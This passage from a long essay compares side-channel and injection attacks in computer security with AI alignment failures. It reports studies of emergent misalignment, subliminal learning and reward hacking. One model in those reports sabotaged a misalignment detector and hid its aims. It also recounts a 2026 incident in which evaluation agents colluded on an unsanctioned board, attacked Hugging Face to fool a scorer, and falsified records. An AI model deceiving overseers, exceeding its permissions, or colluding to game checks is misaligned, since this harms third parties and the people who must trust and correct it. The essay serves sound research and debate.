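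Another commenter, John Maxwell, doubted that the two mindsets differ in kind and thought that most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia. At one company where he had worked, attackers got in because an engineer used the standard print function on a web page instead of the safe version. The company could have found the mistake by searching its code for that function. If most breaches are like this, defenders gain more from dealing with the dangers on their lists than from worrying about missing ones. Similarly, unlisted AI failures add little to the total risk when the risk from listed ones is high.

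Maxwell's example is about today's breaches, but a field that deals with its listed dangers still has to face the unlisted ones. Security people therefore pay attention to oddities that seem harmless. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, gave an example in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, his reply to Schneier. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails used to put a made-up return address at donotreply.com. Somebody registered that domain and began to receive everything sent to it, including bank statements and site information about military bases in Iraq. Companies could avoid this by working out what might reach the address, or by refusing to send mail to any domain they don't control, whether or not it looks dangerous. Felten points out that the second method always protects you, while the first does so only if you're clever.

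### The timing attack

Small variations in a program's running time can reveal secrets, though they also look harmless. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods from the late 1970s, rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In *Announce*, a December 1995 message to a mailing list, the cryptographer Paul Kocher reported that one could find the secret keys without solving these problems, by measuring how long a device took to process messages. He thought quite a few existing products were potentially at risk.

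A secret key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. In a simple version of these methods, the device works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is a one. Multiplications take slightly different times for different numbers. An attacker who knows the messages and the design of the device can guess a bit, calculate how long that step would have taken for each message, and subtract this from the measured times. A correct guess removes some real variation, so the remaining times vary less from message to message, while a wrong guess makes them vary more. The attacker can then use the same measurements to find the next bit.

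*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) reports a test of a timing attack on an ordinary personal computer. Kocher predicted that with 250 measurements the attack would tell a correct guess from an incorrect one about 84 per cent of the time. It did so in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5 per cent. Wrong guesses matter little, because the later steps then stop matching the measurements and the attacker knows to go back.

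People already knew that timing can give away information, and Kocher didn't claim to have discovered it. The mistake was to assume that accidental differences in timing would reveal only a little, such as how many of the key's bits are ones. Saltzer and Schroeder's three categories of violation had covered the attack two decades earlier. One was the unauthorized release of information, even to an intruder who sees only patterns of use and infers the content from them. Their list of security techniques also included shielding a computer so that nobody can pick up its electromagnetic radiation. Yet for about twenty years after RSA was published, designers who could have read all this went on building devices whose timing gave away the key. If a failure counts as listed only when a heading would lead a careful reader to test for it, the timing attack was unlisted. Its mechanism was unforeseen,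 although it fell under a familiar heading.

The obvious remedy is to make every operation take the same time. Kocher warned that this was hard because compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions), memory caches and the processor all introduce timing variations that the programmer doesn't see. Adding random delays only makes the attacker work longer, since the number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise. In his example, delays a hundred times as variable as the original timings raise the number from a thousand to ten million. He thought most attackers couldn't gather that many, but he still considered the margin inadequate.

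Kocher preferred a method he called blinding. The device multiplies each incoming message by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the device is working on, and so cannot predict how long the calculation will take. Random delays are close to what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, because they make a known attack harder. Blinding removes the need to assume that nobody will measure the timing accurately, although Kocher noted that it didn't provably prevent timing attacks.

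### Power analysis

In June 1998 Kocher (1998) announced a second class of attack. He and his colleagues had extracted secret keys from smartcards by measuring the electrical power the cards used during encryption. All of the many cards they tried were vulnerable, and they did not believe that any card on the market was immune.

*Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that designers of encryption traditionally assumed a device gives away nothing beyond its specified inputs and outputs. That assumption failed because a chip's transistors use slightly different amounts of power depending on the data they handle. In the paper's example, the power reading averaged 116.9 units when a particular bit inside a card was a one and 121.9 when it was a zero. Individual readings varied by about 10 units, so a single reading reveals almost nothing about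 the bit. With 4,000 readings, the gap between the two averages is about fifteen times larger than chance error would explain.

The power readings also let an attacker check the key one byte at a time. The card's key had 128 bits, so trying every possible key would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts, which is infeasible. Each of the key's 16 bytes has 256 possible values, so testing them separately takes at most 4,096 checks. The cipher's mathematics was as strong as its designers had thought, but it offered no protection against someone with these readings.

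Kocher's timing paper mentioned power consumption and electromagnetic radiation as possible sources of leaks two years before power analysis was announced, so power analysis was a known unknown for anyone who had read the paper closely. Finding one new class of attack often makes related classes easier to think of, and the number of undiscovered classes may be largest just before somebody finds the first of a family.

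Kocher and colleagues think such attacks are hard to predict because they involve several layers of a system. Mathematicians tested the cipher, programmers wrote the software and engineers designed the chip, and each group made unchecked assumptions about the others' work. Even a merged list of the attacks each group could foresee would not have included this one, since it depended on how a step in the mathematics affected the current in a wire.

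Replacing the cards took time. Kocher's firm reported, in an account on the website of Rambus, which later bought the firm, that it had worked with smartcard vendors for a year and a half to address the power attacks. By 2011, researchers had used such attacks on hundreds of devices, from tiny single-purpose chips to complex ones.

### Thirty years of repairs

The standard defence against timing attacks is constant-time programming. Programmers follow the rule that no secret value may affect which branch of the program runs or which part of memory it reads. In effect the rule is a list of two dangers. Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, call the name a misnomer, because a program can obey the rule and still take varying amounts of time. They mention three ways in which this happens:

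- some processors take longer to multiply certain numbers;
- many processors take longer to divide certain numbers, which the KyberSlash attack exploited in widely used implementations of a new encryption method;
- some data make a processor run hotter, and it slows down to avoid overheating, which an attacker can measure.

The KyberSlash attack is a new instance of an old class, since Kocher named multiplication and division among the causes of uneven timing in 1996, decades before the attack. The slowdown from heat is harder to classify, because his list ended with "a wide variety of other causes", which covers heat but gives no reason to look for it.

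Adjonyo and colleagues then measured how well programmers had dealt with the known dangers. The American standards agency NIST is choosing new digital signature methods that could withstand quantum computers, and it requires candidates to resist timing attacks. Adjonyo and colleagues ran four automatic tools on 302 versions of 15 candidate methods, checked a subset of the alarms by hand, and reported the 26 most critical issues to the developers. Five had been fixed by the time the paper was written. The developers were specialists, timing attacks had been public for thirty years, and the competition tested for them.

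A compiler can undo the protection that a careful programmer has written. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) gives examples of hand-written constant-time code that some compilers turn back into an ordinary branch. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes a compiler that enforces the protection, and warns that even systems with robust security may leak information through timing.

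Two of the four tools check for breaches of the constant-time rule, while the other two time the program and check statistically whether the time depends on the secret. The timing tools need no list of possible causes, so they can also detect leaks that come from the hardware. However, they can't identify the cause of a leak, and a test that finds no timing difference doesn't prove that there is none. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend using them as a "last line of defense" alongside the tools that check for known causes.

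### Attacks on memory, processors and text

Other attack classes also began with an assumption so basic that few people recognized it as one. For decades, programmers assumed that reading one part of a computer's memory leaves the rest unchanged. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that on many modern memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in neighboring rows. This attack class, Rowhammer, became possible because manufacturers had packed memory cells closer together, so an older list of attacks that left it out may have been right about the chips of its day. Manufacturers added protections, but researchers bypassed them in 2020.

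Spectre and Meltdown, which several teams made public in January 2018, are attacks that exploit the way processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the work away. Since the mid-1990s, chip designers had assumed that this discarded work left nothing behind for an attacker to read. But the work changes the contents of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and an attacker can detect the change by timing memory reads. Updates to operating systems largely stopped Meltdown, but Spectre results from the guessing itself, and researchers have continued to find variants. Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, had listed cache hits as a source of timing differences in 1996, but he did not mention the discarded work that Spectre exploits.

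SQL injection, which became public in 1998, exploited programmers' assumption that text typed into a web form would be treated only as data. Programs inserted that text into database commands, so a visitor could write text that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers can in principle prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but new instances still appear when they don't.

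Prompt injection, which users demonstrated on language models in 2022, takes its name from SQL injection. A language model may read an email or a web page on its user's behalf, and if the text contains instructions, the model may follow them. The remedy for SQL injection, which is to keep commands separate from data, is not available because a language model receives both as one stream of text. Developers train models to give priority to the right instructions and restrict what the models can do, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Someone who had summed up SQL injection as "strangers' text ends up being treated as a command" could have predicted prompt injection as soon as people began giving language models documents to read, but someone who had summed it up as "check the text that goes to the database" could not. Whether prompt injection counts as a new class of attack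 therefore depends on how broadly the list defines its classes, and the same is true of alignment failures.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only attack classes that people found and that became famous. It would be useful to know how many new classes appear per decade and whether the rate is falling, but any count would also depend on how finely attacks are divided into classes.

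### Whether alignment is a security problem

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security professional argues that computer security can teach us about AI, despite the usual objection that security has an adversary. She says the adversary matters less than the optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. She imagines a program that takes in one kilobyte of data, where 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would take about 10^2,291 seconds on average to find one of them, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon.

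A commenter on Felten's post thought that chance, given a few billion events, was more devious than any human opponent. That is true of flaws triggered by one input in a billion, which turn up about once a second in a system that receives a billion inputs a second. But only something that searches for the flaws in the dialogue will ever find them.

Training an AI system is a search that repeatedly adjusts the system towards whatever scores highest. If a way of cheating scores higher than honest work, training will tend to move the system towards cheating, though nobody involved wants that. A capable system that plans its own actions also searches. The people who wrote the scoring rule are then like a programmer whose system has to handle inputs that something has selected.

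Researchers who reject the comparison reply that this search does not adapt to the defence. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. If an alignment method produces an AI with acceptable values 99 per cent of the time, training won't adapt to defeat it, so these researchers consider such a method very close to a full solution. They accept that users attack deployed models and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but they say that a possible future adversary doesn't make today's training adversarial.

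This difference probably makes alignment easier than security in at least one respect. How much easier depends on what happens in the other one per cent of cases. If companies trained a hundred powerful systems and each had an independent one per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 per cent. That failure might be minor, or it might be a system that hides its aims from the people testing it. The testers would then face an adversary, whether or not training had been adversarial. Yudkowsky agrees that the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile intelligence, and he writes that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. He and the critics disagree mainly about how hard that is.

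The critics also point out that machine learning tolerates errors that would ruin secure software. One can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance. Adding together the changes from training a model on separate tasks can produce a model that does several of them, and one can also join parts of two different models without further training. Doubling a model's size usually does no harm and often makes it more robust. Reordering the steps of an encryption method, by contrast, would make it produce nonsense or give it a serious flaw.

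These results show that networks tolerate changes that were not chosen to cause trouble, whereas the kilobyte example involves a change that was. Chatbots still work after many random changes to their internals, yet users find wordings that get past their safeguards. The behaviour that random changes leave intact may also be unintended. The network that learned to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese might well keep doing so after someone swapped two of its layers. Tolerance of errors makes it easier to build a system that works, but it is less informative about whether the system is working towards what its makers intended.

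The critics also argue that parents bring up children with decent values, and nobody recommends that they treat a child as a computer under attack. One reply is that parents do childproof their homes, and that careful teachers choose examples from which pupils can't easily learn the wrong rule. The comparison also assumes that an AI, which doesn't start with a human brain, would learn values in much the way a child does.

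Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to any argument about AI that relies on comparisons. They complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, relies on vague theoretical arguments and lengthy parables and analogies. The dialogue about passwords is open to the same complaint, since Yudkowsky wrote both sides of it. The classes of attack really happened, and they are good evidence that a field full of able people can overlook a whole kind of failure for twenty years. They are much weaker evidence about how often AI training goes wrong, because none of them involved a system that learned its goals.

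The histories also count against the premise that one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Power analysis worked on every smartcard that Kocher tried, but no catastrophe followed, and vendors were able to design better cards. Defenders have had many attempts to counter each class of attack and have often needed them, as the timing attack shows. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much AI developers could learn from such attempts before the first one where failure would be catastrophic.

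Kocher told the vendors about the attack, an advantage that AI developers may lack. Developers get a second try after an unforeseen failure in a weak AI system only if somebody notices the failure.

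## Alignment failures that surprised AI researchers

In early 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, noticed an unforeseen failure because a language model gave itself a low mark, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The group was studying how well models can describe themselves. It had fine-tuned some models (trained finished models further on a small set of examples) to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. These models then called themselves "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the examples never used words like "risk".

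Jan Betley and his colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples marked the code as insecure. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as they expected, and rated its code's security at 15 out of 100. It also rated its alignment at 40 out of 100, and the team began to wonder what else had changed.

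Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist married to Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The team then tried harmless questions. When they asked for philosophical thoughts, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans. It suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. It gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The team named the phenomenon emergent misalignment, and Betley called it a "totally accidental finding".

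In control experiments described in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, training on the same requests with secure answers produced no misalignment. Neither did training on the same insecure answers when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The model apparently learned from the original examples that the assistant gives people dangerous code without telling them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open programming model from the Qwen family, and Quanta Magazine reports that the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code.

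Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They compared the model's internal activity before and after such training and found that a pattern they named the "toxic persona" became more active in the misaligned models. Adding the pattern to ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o learned to represent this kind of character from its original training text, and that training on bad answers brings it out.

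### Whether a list had covered it

Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results were. The Decoder reports that the researchers rated the real results "highly surprising", particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Rating a result is easier than predicting it, because the rater is shown a possibility that a tester would have to think of. The researchers were still surprised, which is fairly good evidence that few people in the field would have thought of these results unprompted.

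Two older ideas come close to this result. One is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. By 2024, researchers had shown that this can happen even when the training data is harmless. The other is the "Waluigi effect", the conjecture that training a model to have a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the result supported an increasingly common intuition in the field that all present alignment methods are superficial.

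Emergent misalignment fits under a familiar heading, but its mechanism was unforeseen in February 2025. It was also unlisted then, if a listed failure is one that a reader of the list would have tested for. A reader worried about weakened refusals would have asked the model for something dangerous to see whether it complied. Sztyber-Betley's napalm question was that test, and the model refused. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accordingly treats emergent misalignment as related to the loss of refusals but distinct from it. The Waluigi idea might have led a reader to look for a villainous character, but it gave no reason to look for one in a model trained to write code.

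It is less clear how big a failure this was. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects, and that the measured rate of misbehaviour shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers. Later remedies work well by the usual measures, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that they can leave the misbehaviour hidden until a cue in a conversation brings it back.

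### Traits passed on through numbers

Later in 2025, researchers found that a model could pick up a trait from data that never mentioned it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which they repeated with variations:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
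3. Throw away any answer that contains anything except the numbers and the marks between them.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often says cats. The original researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in a small open Qwen model. One hypothesis is that a model can't change one output without affecting others. If a preference for cats makes the teacher slightly favour certain digits, then a student that learns to favour those digits also comes to favour cats slightly.

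Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. The experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instruction placed before the conversation. They trained one Qwen model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with an instruction that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers with the same instruction, 13 per cent with no instruction, and under 1 per cent with Qwen's usual instruction. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

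Subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger than it first seemed, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

A failure can be fragile and still be missing from every list. Someone who saw "contaminated training data" on a list would check the data and remove anything that referred to the trait. The experimenters filtered their data more strictly than most developers could, leaving only digits, but the model trained on it still acquired the trait.

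Subliminal learning counts as unlisted unless a list has a heading as general as "outputs carry more than their intended content", because the precaution that follows from the nearest narrower heading failed. The opposing reading is that engineers had long trained small models on the output of larger ones so that the student would take on the teacher's abilities, and a taste for cats is one more thing to take on. But that reading would lead someone to expect the taste to pass through text about animals, and here it passed through data that nobody regarded as a message. Kocher's smartcards similarly gave away their keys through the current they drew, and a security researcher who had drawn the general lesson from that episode might have thought to try the experiment.

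### Cheating that spread

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. Researchers had foreseen this failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives five other names for it or for something close to it, including specification gaming and reward tampering, and item 18 of Yudkowsky's list describes an extreme version. In November 2025, however, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat had also begun to misbehave in other ways.

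IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming environments that Anthropic had used in developing its Claude models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. IBTimes UK reports that this surprised the researchers. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in private that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should not admit this, and then told the user that it wanted to help people.

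By November 2025 a careful reader would have known to test for this. Emergent misalignment had been public for nine months, and in June Wang and colleagues had reported that models which learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. This was close to a milder form of what Anthropic found. The spread of learned cheating to other misbehavior was therefore a listed failure when Anthropic published, even if its extent was a surprise. A year earlier, the same result would have fit only under the old headings about cheating itself. Power analysis was similarly foreseeable in 1998, because Kocher's timing paper had already pointed towards it.

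According to The Decoder's headline, strict instructions not to cheat made the sabotage and lying more likely, which is harder to classify than the rest of the finding. The reason may be that a model that cheats despite a ban is also practising disobedience. Someone working from a list of alignment failures would surely have regarded a clear rule against cheating as a precaution.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

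Some reward hacks now happen outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent (a system that carries out a job over many steps by itself) must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were impossible. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation.

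About 1,200 AI agents began leaving one another messages on an unsanctioned board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

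Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. But they had concluded from a description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the string in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. In one case an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first took this as authorisation. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

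*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had wrong beforehand. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that their "notes" to each other were incidental, and that they wanted to steal answer keys. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try to falsify their own records. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified output, though *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

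But Cotra was mistaken about an event that had already happened, which she knew about only from partial reports. That is different from failing to think of a kind of failure, and there is a strong case that this kind was already listed. OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with a ten-year-old example, a boat-racing program that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 against counting on AIs not to cooperate with each other. Inside OpenAI, one team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was. For those leaders it was an omission, since colleagues already knew about the activity.

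The opposing argument starts from the tests that existed before the incident. It was only after the incident that OpenAI built its test for whether a model will compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, acknowledges that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test with a faulty task that has no permitted solution. If two leading companies already had headings for each pattern but no test for the behaviour, perhaps the headings were too broad to count as predicting it. Testing each of the four patterns alone would also leave their six possible pairs untested.

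That argument is weakened by the fact that OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had not been running the monitors on these evaluations. On balance, the incident looks like a set of listed failures the company didn't guard against, in a combination it hadn't imagined.

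There is also some evidence that learned cheating contributed. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, researchers trained a version of their Opus model to reward hack. The trained model took part in unauthorised attacks in every simulated replay of recent incidents, while the version from before this training never did. Ordinary evaluations barely distinguished the cheating model from a well-behaved one.

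### Whether the lists are filling up

If lists of AI risks were nearly complete, each new one would mostly repeat the others. The best-known attempt to compare them is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects the risks named in published frameworks and sorts them. It covers all harms from AI, not only alignment failures. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version in December, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the number of categories to over 1,700.

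The coverage counts date from the repository's first version in 2024. MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory that worked on the repository, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all the frameworks. The repository divided risks into 23 subdomains, and ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the frameworks mentioned 34 per cent of these on average and 70 per cent at most. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reports that 63 per cent of frameworks dealt with unfair discrimination and 2 per cent with the welfare and rights of AI systems.

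These are gaps between lists. They show that anyone who relies on a single framework will miss a lot, partly because many frameworks are meant to cover only one area. Merging the lists closes such gaps, and much of that work is already done in the repository.

The figures can't reveal a gap shared by all the lists, because they compare the lists only with one another. A framework could have covered all 23 subdomains in 2024, scoring 100 per cent, without giving researchers any reason to ask a coding model about its wishes. The 200 categories added in December 2025, an average of about 22 from each of nine frameworks, don't show how much the earlier lists missed either, because a new category may be an old worry under another name. The number of new categories with no counterpart among the earlier entries would be more useful, and the amount of overlap can also support a statistical estimate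 of what every list has missed.

The surprises of 2025 all involved kinds of misbehaviour that already had names, such as deception, sabotage or dangerous advice, but people hadn't foreseen the training that would produce them. Lists of bad behaviour may therefore be much more complete than lists of causes, and a developer who tests only the listed causes will miss some of the ways that training can produce familiar misbehaviour.

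Alignment failures can be hard to predict even when they have names. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to predict whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a named failure, such as sycophancy. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no cases, where guessing gets half right, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 per cent and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0. A purpose-built forecaster, which combined a close reading of the data with the record of earlier training runs, reached 69.7. Because every question named the failure, these scores don't measure how well the systems can spot a failure that has no name.

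### Which surprises become public

Researchers publish startling results much more readily than expected ones. If twenty teams each try an odd experiment and one model starts praising Hitler, readers will probably hear only about that one. The published cases therefore don't show how often training goes wrong in unforeseen ways. The first reports may also exaggerate the effects, as seems to have happened with subliminal learning.

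In Chen and colleagues' test set, only about 22 per cent of the combinations of model, dataset and failure showed a significant increase in the failure, although most of the benchmark's datasets contained misbehaviour the researchers had planted. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural, human-written data made models broadly misaligned only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They reported this in an appendix, along with their early result on learned cheating.

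Selective publication matters less for judging whether the lists were incomplete. A single genuine unlisted failure shows that they were, however many uneventful experiments went unpublished, and emergent misalignment is such a failure. How much these failures add to the risk of catastrophe is a separate question. Nobody was hurt in the laboratory cases, and a model whose outputs openly call for enslaving humanity is easier to deal with than one whose misalignment is hidden.

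Incidents inside companies are probably underreported, since a company has reasons to keep an embarrassing failure to itself. METR acknowledges knowing that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and says this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

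A company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. If it hadn't, the public would have known about a serious attack on Hugging Face but not that AI agents had carried it out.

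## The reply that unforeseen solutions will also appear

In the earlier example of ten listed failures, an unlisted solution with a 23 per cent chance of arriving in time was enough to offset the risk from failures missing from the list. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on how likely such solutions are. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky gives them too little weight, while Yudkowsky thinks surprises are mostly bad in a problem like this one.

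### Christiano's disjunctive hopes

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that hopes about alignment "can be disjunctive" just as fears can, meaning that one of them coming true could be enough. He mentions several that aren't part of his own plans. Developers might get powerful systems by training them to imitate human thinking, which in 2022 he gave roughly an even chance of being economically competitive. Training might select AIs that raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. People may also be able to verify a solution they could not have found, since in almost every field checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

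He adds that hopes may be more disjunctive than fears, because somebody will almost certainly be trying to solve alignment, while an AI that is trying to cause trouble exists only if people have already failed at a significant part of the problem. This argument applies less to the failures that lead to such an AI, because they can happen without anybody trying to cause them. For example, the team that discovered emergent misalignment produced it while studying something else.

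Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky treats AI and researchers unequally is about how much each side has to specify. Someone who claims that a future AI will find a way around a safeguard doesn't have to say which way, only that at least one exists. The claim that future researchers will find a way to make a method work has the same form. Yudkowsky, however, objects to training with interpretability tools, which reveal what goes on inside a network, and that is only one use of the tools. To show that the research won't succeed, Christiano argues, he would have to address the strongest existing proposals and then argue that people will still find his objections hard to overcome when they know more.

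Christiano also thinks that the failures so far are weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky's institute tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Christiano replies that the institute would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. In 2022 he thought that society had spent very little effort on alignment and mostly did not know how hard it was, though he allowed that it might be very hard.

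Yudkowsky argues that people are hopeful because they never describe their hopes concretely. For example, they talk about an AI that merely helps humans. When asked how powerful it is, they picture it producing complete recipes for molecular machinery, but when asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof. They don't notice that these are different systems because nobody has written down what the AI is supposed to do. Hoping for an unforeseen solution is the extreme case, since there is nothing to write down.

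Nobody can list unforeseen solutions in advance, which is a sound reason not to plan around one. But nobody can list unforeseen failures either, so a forecaster who counts the failures needs some other reason to leave out the solutions. Christiano would not plan around an unforeseen solution either. He warns against picking an unlikely hope and planning as if it will come true, because even if alignment turns out to be easy, you would probably have predicted the wrong way for it to be easy. If he is right and people survive, it will quite possibly be because of something that was not near the top of anybody's list.

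### Karnofsky's story about luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, relies more on luck than on ingenuity in his essay *Success without dignity* (2023). The title refers to Yudkowsky's suggestion that, because humanity's chance of survival was near zero, people working on AI risk should aim to help it "die with dignity". Karnofsky gives humanity a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by AI, even if the groups working on the problem come up with nothing highly surprising and do not grow.

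In his story, somebody has to build AI of roughly human ability that does what its makers intend. He thinks danger is likely by default but depends on things that are hard to predict, such as how often a system can score better by deceiving its supervisors, and whether a network learns the goal of doing what its supervisor hopes for more easily than that of maximizing reward. At that level of ability, simple precautions might be enough. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to make the best case they can that other AIs are dangerous, while people investigate a random sample of these arguments in depth and penalize the spurious ones.

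Well-behaved AIs might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and do much of the remaining work. They might find a cheap method of alignment that becomes standard, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. They might also patch security holes so well that people can contain even extremely capable AIs.

Almost all the luck in this story comes from named possibilities turning out well. These are known unknowns, and a forecaster who has considered them has already allowed for them. Karnofsky leaves room for the unforeseen in only a couple of places. He mentions two lines of research that might let developers train AIs on their own internal states, and says he would not be terribly surprised if three more equally promising approaches emerged within a couple of years. He also says that "something else" might change the situation decisively. The story is therefore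 a better answer to people who are almost certain of doom than to people who worry that their list of failures is too short.

Karnofsky considers three objections:

- AI could quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, before anyone has well-behaved systems of human ability.
- It may be very hard to reach human ability without creating a system with ambitious, misaligned aims.
- A few misaligned AIs might be able to cause a catastrophe that a much larger number of aligned AIs could not stop.

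He thinks each of the three objections is plausible but less than 50 per cent likely to be right. If each had a 49 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time. This fits his figure of more than 10 per cent, though he doesn't do the calculation himself. Someone who gave each objection an 80 per cent chance would put the chance that all three are wrong below one per cent, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's view.

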